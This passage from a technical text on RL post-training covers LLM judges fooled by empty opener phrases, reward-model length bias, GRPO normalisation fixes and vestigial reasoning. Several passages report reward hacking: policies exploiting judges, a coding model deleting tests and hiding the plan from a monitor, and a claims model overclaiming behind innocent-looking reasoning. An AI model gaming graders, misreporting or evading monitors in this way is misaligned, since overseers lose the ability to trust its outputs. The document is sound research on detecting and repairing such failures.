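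So a judge that correctly grades nearly all the answers it receives before training can be wrong about nearly all those it receives by the end. Banning the known phrases wouldn't prevent this. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to their openers, and tried a few on GPT-4o. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." half the time and "mental process" 16% of the time.

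### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Larger judges did not reliably have lower false-positive rates. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest rate, but it was useless as a grader because its verdicts hardly agreed with people's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. This pattern may be specific to Qwen, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is about the same size as the fairly resistant Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 76.9% of empty responses.

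Zhao and colleagues tentatively explain the rise among the largest models. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question itself, and compared the reference answer with its own solution. When the two matched, it output YES even though the response contained no answer. They suspect that large models in general are prone to this.

In one of two experiments relevant to this idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference answer. As the explanation predicts, the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on the high-school problems of MATH, and from 54.0% to zero on AIME, a set of competition problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must be misleading the judge there. Removing the question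 is also risky for such tasks, because a grader often needs it to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

The other experiment asked the judge to reason in writing before its verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. This changed the average false-positive rates, in percent, as follows:

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 87.6 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 |
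| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 54.0 → 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1 → 77.9 | 85.6 → 42.5 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4 → 96.7 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 89.1 → 57.4 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these techniques depend heavily on the model and the subject, and should be used with caution. The figures also support their explanation more strongly than the paper claims. Once the judges reasoned in writing, all four accepted fewer empty responses as the problems got harder. No Llama judge had shown this pattern before. Written reasoning lets a judge try to solve the problem itself, and the judge will usually reach the reference answer on a grade-school problem but often miss it on a competition problem. But the experiment changed the prompt and the voting together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

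### Repairing the judge

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained the judge on more empty responses. They started from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and sampled 20,000 of its questions. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write a step-by-step solution to each one, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. A typical example states only that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

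None of the ten test phrases was in the added data, yet the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of empty responses on average and 2.9% at worst. It did not become too strict either, as its accuracy on VerifyBench was 94.5% and its agreement with human graders matched GPT-4o's.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from the original 160,000 examples. An earlier judge, trained from the same starting model on those examples alone, had an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the starting model. The truncated solutions helped most in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels in the original set came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the same judge used in the collapsed run. Apparently, a judge that accepts empty responses can still label ordinary ones well, and a model trained on those labels picks up little of the weakness.

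Those tests used fixed phrases, whereas a policy in training can keep trying new ones. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report in *AdvJudge-Zero* that training with an original judge collapsed in five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K. After hardening the judge, they report no collapses in ten runs on either dataset.

### Length and self-praise

Creative writing has no reference answer, so the reward depends entirely on the grader's preferences. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on writing with two kinds of reward. In the first, an ordinary reward model gave each response a single score. In the second, another model critiqued two responses and scored them against each other. A response's advantage was then +1 if it beat another response from its own group and −1 otherwise.

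The single-score run produced longer responses and much more self-praise, meaning passages after the actual text that explain how well it meets the request:

| Model | Mean response length | Mean length of self-justifying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a single score | 1,872 | 417 |
| Trained on comparisons | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on examples, for reference | 1,251 | 125 |

Self-justification made up 22% of the average response in the single-score run and about 4% in the comparison run. It accounted for more than half of the difference in response length between the two runs. The length bonus was hidden in the reward model's preferences, unlike the explicit length rewards in the previous section.

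The single-score run's responses also became mostly gibberish, yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public writing test, higher than any other model in the study. It scored 2.83 on the researchers' own test set, where scores tracked human judgement, against 3.84 for the comparison run.

This is decent evidence that the kind of grader matters, but the two runs also used different training algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. The effect also depended on the starting model. When Jia and colleagues began with a model that had already learned from examples, human graders saw little difference between the two methods. The comparison version won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120.

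The single-score reward model predicted human preferences better than the comparison model, choosing the preferred response in 64.7% of pairs on a set of cultural and creative writing, against 57.5%. As with the LLM judges, accuracy on ordinary text was a poor guide to how well the grader would hold up in training. Single-score models can still be useful. The grader that exposed the gibberish on the researchers' own test set was one, but no policy had been optimising against it.

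### Graders of single steps

Process supervision relies on a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that such models tend to favour longer steps. The researchers lengthened existing steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model reword them at length. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

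Length bias affects which solutions a process reward model picks. In one test, Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, and the process reward model chose the one whose weakest step had the highest score. Its choices were correct 44.8% of the time and averaged 556 tokens. After Zheng and colleagues trained it to separate correctness from length, its choices were correct 49.2% of the time and averaged 313 tokens. Subtracting points for length instead shortened the choices to an average of 495 tokens and left accuracy unchanged.

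Process reward models are also too lenient in general. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that one of them, Qwen-PRM-7B, accepts 95% of correct steps but rejects only 31% of wrong ones. The paper links this leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human-graded steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A grader with Qwen-PRM-7B's error rates would still be right about 78% of the time on a set with that share of correct steps.

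Even a grader that judges the correctness of every step perfectly could encourage padding, because a pointless restatement of a true fact is a correct step. Process-supervised GRPO counts the scores of later steps toward each token's advantage, so an extra step with an above-average score raises the advantage of every token before it.

### How a rewarded word spreads

A grader's preference can outlast the training run in which it first mattered. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. The company noticed the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1, when use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. The text was readable and often harmless, so this case is milder than "Thought Process:", but it started in a similar way.

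Most mentions of goblins came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which was prompted to use playful language. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

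That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so training one can easily change the other.

The habit could also spread through later training data. Developers often use a model's outputs to fine-tune it further. If the reward has already made goblins common in those outputs, the model learns to mention them even where no reward favours them, and its next outputs contain more. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics. This shows that the habit could have spread through fine-tuning, but doesn't measure how much of the increase came from it.

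OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention them.

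## How the training formula treats long wrong answers

Padding can grow even when the checker never makes a mistake and the reward has no bonus for length. One explanation is the way GRPO averages its updates. Wrong answers to the same question all get the same penalty, however long they are. The formula spreads that penalty over the tokens in the answer, so the longer a wrong answer is, the smaller the penalty on each token.

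### Dividing by length

Leaving out the optional KL penalty, the full GRPO objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\Big(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\Big)\right], \qquad m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of one token, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is that token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the software sampled the rollout. The factor that matters for padding is $1/|o_i|$, which averages over the tokens in each rollout before the formula averages over rollouts. Each token's effective weight is therefore $A_i/|o_i|$:

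| Response | Advantage | Weight of each token |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 |

Suppose a rollout has already made a mistake that it won't recover from. It can stop at 100 tokens or ramble on to 1,000, and it will be wrong either way. Without the division, both choices get −1 and neither gains on the other. With the division, stopping gets −0.01 and rambling gets −0.001. If the policy rambles with probability $p$, the expected change in the logit for rambling is proportional to

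$$p(1-p)\,\big[-0.001-(-0.01)\big] = 0.009\,p(1-p)$$

This is positive, so rambling becomes more likely even though training penalises it. This happens because the probabilities of rambling and stopping must add up to 1, and training penalises stopping ten times as much. In a rollout that already has the right answer, the sign is reversed and the policy learns to stop sooner.

The effect is limited because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If the policy is just as likely to ramble after a good start as after a bad one, the push towards rambling in wrong rollouts cancels the push towards stopping in correct ones. Wrong answers get longer only if the policy has some sign that the current attempt is going badly, such as an intermediate result that makes no sense. A hard question isn't enough, since every rollout in the group faces it. The cosine reward of Yeo and colleagues created a much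 broader incentive because it did not depend on such a sign.

Average length can still rise when the policy has such a sign, because correct answers can only shrink to the working they need, while wrong ones can grow until they hit the length limit.

Padding that arises this way is a by-product that training fails to remove. It isn't reward hacking in the strict sense, because deleting the padding from a wrong answer doesn't change the answer's score.

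### Taking the division out

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that the formula could be partly responsible for the steady growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses during training. DeepSeek had trained that model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Many people took the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work.

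Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides the advantage by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of the actual length. If the constant is 1,000, each token of a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.001, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. Rambling therefore does not reduce the penalty per token.

Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without it, a lone correct rollout out of eight has an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a correct rollout in an evenly split group. Any junk in the lone correct rollout then gets 1.75 times as much reinforcement as it would in the evenly split group, instead of 2.65 times. The change would also have reduced the effect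 of the length bonus that Chen and colleagues tested. In the earlier example of eight wrong answers whose rewards differed by 0.04, the advantages would be ±0.02 instead of ±1.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using questions from MATH. The reward was 1 for a response containing the correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Under both methods, responses got longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics tests, wrong responses were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and reasoning performance did not get worse. They found a similar difference in length on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text.

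This is good evidence for the account. But Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Responses also grew under the corrected formula, so the bias explains only part of the growth. The experiment measured length rather than content, so some of the extra text in wrong answers may have been real attempts to solve the problem.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a fine-tuning method similar to GRPO, one trained on both correct and wrong responses and the other on correct responses alone. The version that included wrong responses produced longer outputs. The formula encourages length only through wrong answers, so it could explain this difference, but learning from failures could also lengthen responses for other reasons, such as by discouraging quick guesses.

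The published objective for PPO, the method Yeo and colleagues used, doesn't divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where text is packed into contexts of a fixed length and dividing by length is dividing by a constant. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same division introduces the bias. Length growth in PPO runs that used this software is therefore weaker evidence of improved reasoning than it seemed.

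### Averaging over all the tokens

*DAPO* (2025) links the formula to meaningless text most directly. The paper describes a training system built by the Chinese company ByteDance with university partners. Its developers noticed that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. They argue that GRPO can't penalise these patterns effectively because it gives the tokens in long samples so little weight. In their runs with the original averaging, entropy and response length both rose in a way they considered unhealthy.

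The light weighting also means that the model learns less from each useful step in a long correct response. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes the same problem with the verbose loops in a GRPO-trained model, where many low-value tokens share the credit with the few steps that decide the answer.

DAPO's remedy is to add up the contributions of all the tokens in a group and divide by their total number:

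$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}}{\sum_{i}|o_i|}\right]$$

The token contribution $m_{i,t}$ is the same as in GRPO, apart from a looser upper clip. Two tokens with the same advantage in the same group now have the same weight, however long their responses are. A rollout's length still slightly affects the weight of its tokens, because it counts toward the group's total token count. For example, if a group has 16 rollouts of 1,000 tokens each and one doubles in length, the weight of every token in the group falls by about 6%. Under GRPO, the tokens in the longer rollout would lose half their weight and the other rollouts would be unaffected.

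The developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on mathematics problems and added their changes one at a time. They scored each version on AIME 2024:

| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + a looser upper clip | 38 |
| + a penalty near the length limit | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + sampling until no group is all correct or all wrong | 50 |

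Averaging over tokens added only one point. The developers valued it more for making training stable and keeping the growth in length healthier. Two earlier changes had already dealt with overlong responses, which may have left less for this one to fix. The scores also don't measure how much gibberish disappeared.

The first change in the table concerns responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Trainers usually mark these as wrong, although the reasoning may have been sound up to that point. DAPO left them out of the update, which raised the score by six points. In principle, this gives rambling another advantage, because a failing rollout gets a penalty only if it stops before the limit. The later penalty discourages this by growing over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit of 20,480.

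Another way to manage overlong responses is to start training with a low length limit and raise it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a three-stage schedule with limits of 8,192, 16,384 and 24,576 tokens. A low limit keeps rambling short early in training, but it doesn't change how the formula weights a wrong answer that finishes within the limit.

### Disagreement about the direction of the bias

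Practitioners disagree about which average causes the problem. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, blames averaging over all the tokens and recommends averaging within each response first, as GRPO's original formula does. Verma argues that a long wrong answer spreads its penalty thinly across its tokens, but this happens only when averaging within each response first, the method the book recommends.

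The confusion probably comes from looking at the response as a whole. Averaging over all the tokens does give long responses more total influence on the update, but the policy's choice of whether to stop depends on the weight on the token where it makes that choice. Verma gives no measurements that favour the opposite conclusion.

*SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the mathematics of signals, makes a similar argument to explain short outputs. It says that a long wrong response spreads a fixed penalty over more tokens, and that this suppresses long outputs more strongly over time. By the arithmetic above, spreading a fixed penalty over more tokens should suppress long outputs less.

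The paper's measurements of GRPO and two later variants, GSPO and GMPO, are still useful. GSPO compares the probability of the whole response before and after an update instead of going token by token. Models trained with GRPO wrote 545 to 668 tokens on average, while those trained with GSPO or GMPO wrote 244 to 396, with competitive and sometimes better accuracy. So the choice of formula can roughly halve the length of a model's reasoning, even if the paper's explanation for the difference is doubtful. Fine-tuning on worked solutions also shortened responses, reducing the average from 907 tokens to 604 before any reinforcement learning.

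### A related effect in PPO

PPO can favour long wrong answers even if the software doesn't divide by length. It usually calculates advantages with a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V$ is the second PPO model's estimate of future reward, and $\delta_t$ measures how much better or worse the result at token $t$ was than $V$ predicted. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the effect of $\delta_t$ extends to earlier tokens.

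Suppose a wrong answer gets −1 at its last token, $\gamma$ is 1, and the second model predicts a reward of 0 at every token. The only surprise comes at the end, so a token $k$ places earlier gets $-\lambda^k$. If $\lambda$ is 1, every token gets −1. If $\lambda$ is 0.95, a token 100 places from the end gets only −0.006, and the penalties add up to about −20 whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. The average penalty per token is −0.20 for the short answer and −0.02 for the long one.

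The formula again penalizes ending a wrong answer more than rambling on. A token that ends the answer gets the full −1, while a token that starts another 900 tokens of rambling gets almost no penalty. The token that ends a correct answer gets the full +1, so the policy learns to finish quickly. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes the difference if the formula doesn't divide by length, but it usually makes the advantages noisier.

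This argument assumes that the second model's estimate doesn't fall until the end of the answer. If it falls to −1 as soon as the mistake occurs, the penalty lands on the mistake. The estimate then already matches the final reward, so training doesn't favour rambling after that point. PPO could therefore avoid a problem that outcome-only GRPO can't, provided the second model is good at detecting when an answer can no longer succeed.

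### Runs in which the reasoning disappeared

In some runs, reinforcement learning has reduced the reasoning to almost nothing. These runs don't necessarily contradict the account, because the GRPO formula favours short correct answers as well as long wrong ones. It is harder to determine whether the formula caused the reasoning to shrink.

GRPO's weighting by response length probably skewed training in *Thinkless* (2025), which trained a model to choose between long and short reasoning by writing a control token. With standard GRPO, the model came to use one mode far too much, and in one experiment it consistently chose short reasoning however difficult the question was. The paper attributes this to unbalanced updates of the control token. Under GRPO, that token's weight shrinks as the response gets longer, so the model learns much less from each long response than from each short one. Once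 the developers rebalanced the weights, the model first preferred long reasoning, which was more accurate, and then learned to use short reasoning for the simpler questions.

In three other cases, the model has to choose from a few options given in the prompt, so a response with no reasoning can still be right quite often. On a competition problem, such a response would almost always be wrong.

In the first case, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Meta to decide whether online content broke a policy. When the models were rewarded only for the correct label, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Many were extremely brief or meaningless, followed by just "True" or "False".

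GRPO's division by length is unlikely to be the main reason the explanations got shorter. The Meta researchers had already adopted normalisation at the level of the whole response to reduce length bias, and the objective they print doesn't divide by length. More likely, the explanations got shorter because they did little to improve the label. The researchers observed that the model increasingly wrote rationales to fit a label instead of working from the content to a decision. If an explanation doesn't help the model choose, shortening it doesn't make the label less accurate, and a long one gives the model more chances to abandon a correct label. Training also had no KL penalty to keep the explanations near their original length.

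The collapse exaggerated the improvement in one safety measure. Factual errors in the explanations fell during training, but largely because the shorter explanations contained fewer factual claims.

The second case is a model that picks the best answer from several attempts. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen2.5 models a mathematics question with five candidate solutions and rewarded them for a correct final answer. Responses quickly became shorter at all three model sizes. The models typically just copied the placeholder "reasoning process here" from their instructions into the space for reasoning.

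This run used GRPO with the division by length, so the formula may have sped up the shrinkage. But Liu, Chen and colleagues used the same division on a similar base model, also with questions from MATH, and the model's responses grew longer. The most obvious difference is that the prompts in this run included candidate solutions. Qi and colleagues also think this is the likely reason for the shrinkage, and their results support them. Their largest model answered 79.2% of MATH questions correctly, and in 75.6% of all cases it did so by copying a correct candidate. When they trained a version without any reasoning, accuracy fell only slightly.

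The third case is the forecasting model from *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, whose responses grew very long late in training and then fell to nine tokens. The reward is a better explanation for this than GRPO's division, because the run used DAPO's average over all tokens instead. A correct label earned +3 and a wrong one −3, and the format added or subtracted up to 1 point. A nine-token response with the right format therefore scored +4 if it was correct and −2 if it was wrong. A response that hit the 3,600-token limit without giving an answer would have scored −3 or −4, so once many responses were that long, a short guess in the right format scored higher than they did even when it was wrong.

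The token limit may also have contributed to the shorter responses. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) notes that length often rises and then falls during reinforcement learning. It also warns that training with a window of about 4,000 tokens may shorten the responses of a model that normally uses 16,000 or more, regardless of the length reward.

The forecasting researchers also fine-tuned a model on examples of reasoning and then trained it with Dr. GRPO. In this test, one of the few from 2026 of how the corrected formula affects length, the reasoning became shorter. The model often gave superficial justifications, such as calling one idea "more recent" when neither had a date. A model trained with DAPO after the same fine-tuning still reasoned coherently, but both scored 71.35%. A third model, trained to output only the label, scored 77.1%, which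 suggests that rewarding accuracy gave the other two little incentive to keep reasoning on this task.

When the researchers penalised responses shorter than 600 characters in the original DAPO setup and strengthened its KL penalty, the model started writing some text before the label again. It repeated the same three or four sentences.

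## Useless text that accompanies correct answers

GRPO's division by length tends to lengthen wrong answers and shorten correct ones, so it can't explain useless text in correct answers. A common explanation is that this text gets some of the credit for the correct answer.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn calls such text a spandrel, a biologist's term for a feature that arises as a side effect of something useful. Suppose a model reasons well but needlessly repeats a word before giving the right answer. Training makes the whole rollout more likely, including the repetition, so the model is more likely to repeat a word at the same point when it next reasons that way. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and keeps wearing them.

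One of 1a3orn's examples was OpenAI's o3 repeating words such as "illusions" in a way that is hard to read as thought, but that example now looks doubtful. In the 2026 discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a researcher who had helped publish o3 transcripts wrote that the extreme repetition seems to come almost entirely from later safety training, which included fine-tuning on the chain of thought itself, and not from the earlier reinforcement learning alone. If that is right, o3's loops are not a side effect of rewarding correct answers, though outsiders can't check the claim because OpenAI has not published the training details.

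Caleb Biddulph makes a broader version of the argument in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*. Vestigial reasoning is text that accompanied high reward during training but doesn't help the model reach its answer. It can be fluent and plausible, and may even state the true reason for the answer.

### A loan model without its reasoning

Biddulph's test used a model that Andy Arditi and colleagues had trained to approve or reject loan applications. They rewarded decisions that matched a simple hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow the rule without mentioning it, and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead.

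Biddulph predicted that the trained model would give similar answers with no reasoning. Arditi tested this by forcing each response to begin with the tag that introduces the recommendation. One version of the test kept the original prompt, which asks for an analysis first, and the other used a prompt that asks only for a recommendation.

| Condition | Agreement with the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then answer | 99.5% |
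| Immediate answer, original prompt | 73.6% |
| Immediate answer, modified prompt | 81.3% |

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, because the model can usually do the work without it, and attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. Changing the prompt's instructions recovered 7.7 of the 25.9 lost points, which gives that explanation some support.

But the loss is larger than it looks, because there are only two possible answers. If half the applications deserve approval under the rule, guessing would score 50%, and the model keeps only 48% to 63% of its lead over guessing when it answers immediately. The reasoning may have encoded part of the decision, for example in wording that the model uses only for Canadians and refers back to when it answers. Briefly training the model further on immediate answers would help settle this. If accuracy returned to 99.5% within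 a few examples, the format probably caused the loss.

A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* described a similar case. A model that filed reimbursement claims was rewarded for getting more money and penalised for openly planning to lie. It learned to claim too much while its reasoning looked innocent, and it kept doing so when the commenter deleted the reasoning. That makes the result clearer than the loan test's, though the report is informal.

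Both cases suggest that a model can keep writing reasoning it hardly needs. They don't show how training produced that reasoning or whether training would make a useless phrase more common.

### Rollouts without the phrase count too

The spandrel argument relies on the idea that training reinforces everything in a successful rollout. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state formally that a success reinforces every token equally, "including irrelevant preamble and filler". This fairly describes one rollout, but it leaves out the successful rollouts that didn't contain the filler.

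Suppose a model opens 10% of its responses to a question with "Let me think about this", and the phrase has no effect on the answer. Out of 100 correct rollouts, about ten contain the phrase. Training on those ten makes the phrase more likely, but training on the other 90 makes it less likely, because they reinforce other openings and the probabilities of all openings have to add up to 1.

*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each push. We can simplify by treating the phrase as a single token with probability $p$. If the model writes the phrase in a rollout with advantage $A$, the phrase's logit rises by $\eta A(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the model writes something else, the phrase's logit falls by $\eta A p$. Both changes reverse when the advantage is negative. With $p = 0.1$ and equal advantages, the ten rollouts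 that contain the phrase raise its logit by $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ units of $\eta A$, and the other 90 lower it by $90 \times 0.1 = 9$ units, so the pushes cancel.

The general result takes one more line. Let $s_1$ be the chance of success if the model writes the phrase at a given point, $s_0$ the chance if it doesn't, and $b$ the baseline. For a reward of 1 or 0, the expected push, before the step size, is

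$$p(1-p)(s_1-b) - (1-p)p(s_0-b) = p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)$$

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average gradient. Mishra and colleagues include the general proof but don't apply it to filler. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives an equivalent formula, in which the expected change in a token's logit is the step size times the token's probability times its advantage. The advantage is how much the token improves the expected result, which here is $(1-p)(s_1-s_0)$.

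If a phrase has a probability of 10% and raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it therefore gets an expected push of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.009$, while a phrase with no effect gets an expected push of zero.

Both success rates refer to the same point in the response, which matters for 1a3orn's stumble. Rollouts with the stumble may succeed far more often than average because it tends to follow good reasoning. But rollouts that reason just as well without stumbling succeed equally often, and reinforcing them makes the stumble less likely. The sampler picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so comparing rollouts from the same point resembles a randomised trial. Training makes the phrase more likely on average only if writing it at that point improves the result, even if the phrase is more common in correct rollouts overall.

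### One group of eight

In a group where the phrase never appears, the pushes on it cancel exactly, because the advantages sum to zero. When it does appear, they usually leave a push in one direction. Take eight rollouts, four of them correct, and suppose the phrase has a probability of 0.1 at the start of the response and appears in just one rollout. To keep the arithmetic simple, the advantages here are the reward minus the group mean, which gives +0.5 for a correct rollout and −0.5 for a wrong one. If the rollout with the phrase is correct, the pushes on the phrase are:

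| Rollouts | Number | Push from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the phrase | 1 | +0.5 × 0.9 = +0.45 | +0.45 |
| Correct, without it | 3 | −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Wrong, without it | 4 | +0.5 × 0.1 = +0.05 | +0.20 |
| All | 8 | | +0.50 |

Dividing by eight gives an average push of +0.0625, before multiplying by the learning rate. If the rollout with the phrase is wrong, the push is −0.0625. A useless phrase is equally likely to appear in a correct or a wrong rollout of this group, so the average over the two cases is zero. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, which doubles both figures to 0.125 but leaves the average at zero.

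The claim that training reinforces everything in a successful rollout covers only the first of these outcomes, not the second or the many groups in which the phrase doesn't appear.

### How useless text survives anyway

An average push of zero doesn't remove useless text, because the reward doesn't consistently increase or reduce it. Other effects can then determine how common it becomes.

Chance is the simplest explanation. Across groups of eight rollouts with four correct, including groups in which the phrase doesn't appear, the push on a useless phrase has a standard deviation of about 0.053, roughly six times the steady push on the phrase that raised success by ten points. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that a token with little influence on the result gets a noisy signal that depends mostly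 on the other tokens in the response. Over many updates, the useless phrase's probability can drift a long way. Biddulph has suggested something similar for o3's odd vocabulary, comparing it to a language that changes because nothing keeps it in place.

Drift has no preferred direction, though, so it could explain why one model picks up a particular habit and another doesn't. It would be a poor explanation if the same habit grew in many separate runs.

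Text can also remain because it used to help. Suppose a phrase appears 30% of the time and raises the chance of success by 20 points, perhaps because it leads the model to reread the question. The expected push toward the phrase is $0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.042$, so it spreads. If the model later learns to get the same answer without the phrase, the push falls to zero, and the phrase stays about as common as it was by then. This is vestigial reasoning in the strict sense, and it can arise even if training never rewards useless text. Biddulph describes a race between written reasoning and the model's internal computation to learn the task, with the reasoning patterns "ossified" when training converges.

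Biddulph considers one example especially clear. OpenAI trained a coding model on tasks it could pass by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised mentions of this plan, the model wrote long attempts to solve the problem and then deleted the tests anyway. Biddulph guesses that the attempts were useful before the model discovered the trick, and that training never gave it a reason to drop them. This is plausible, but nobody in that discussion had traced how the reasoning changed during training.

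Even a small disadvantage from the extra text would break the tie between $s_1$ and $s_0$. For example, if the text sometimes makes a response exceed its length limit, $s_1$ is slightly lower than $s_0$ and the expected push is negative. Biddulph accepts that a length penalty would probably remove vestigial reasoning.

The formula can explain some of the evidence for vestigial reasoning without any useless text gaining credit. Arditi and colleagues tried various hidden rules and checked how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute. Training tended to make the model mention the attribute more if using it initially went with correct answers, and less if using it went with wrong ones. For example, a model that mentions an applicant's net income will usually favour high earners, which helps if the rule is to approve applicants with a positive net income and hurts if the rule is the reverse.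 Biddulph takes the pattern as support for the view that training reinforces whatever correlates with reward. But the text probably affects the decision here, so $s_1$ and $s_0$ differ and training is responding to the text's effect on the answer.

### What the shared weights do

The derivation treats the phrase's logit at each point as a separate quantity. In a real model, the same weights produce every logit, so an update at one point also changes the probabilities at others.

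Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, recorded the log-probability of every token before and after individual GRPO steps on mathematics problems. Nearly half of the tokens moved against their rollout's advantage, becoming less likely in correct rollouts or more likely in wrong ones, and the proportions were very similar in both groups. The mismatch largely disappeared when they trained only on the correct rollouts.

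To a first approximation, the change in token $j$'s log-probability is

$$\Delta\log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j\lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq j}A_k\langle g_j,g_k\rangle\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The first term is token $j$'s own contribution. The second adds the contributions of all the other tokens, each weighted by how closely its gradient aligns with $g_j$.

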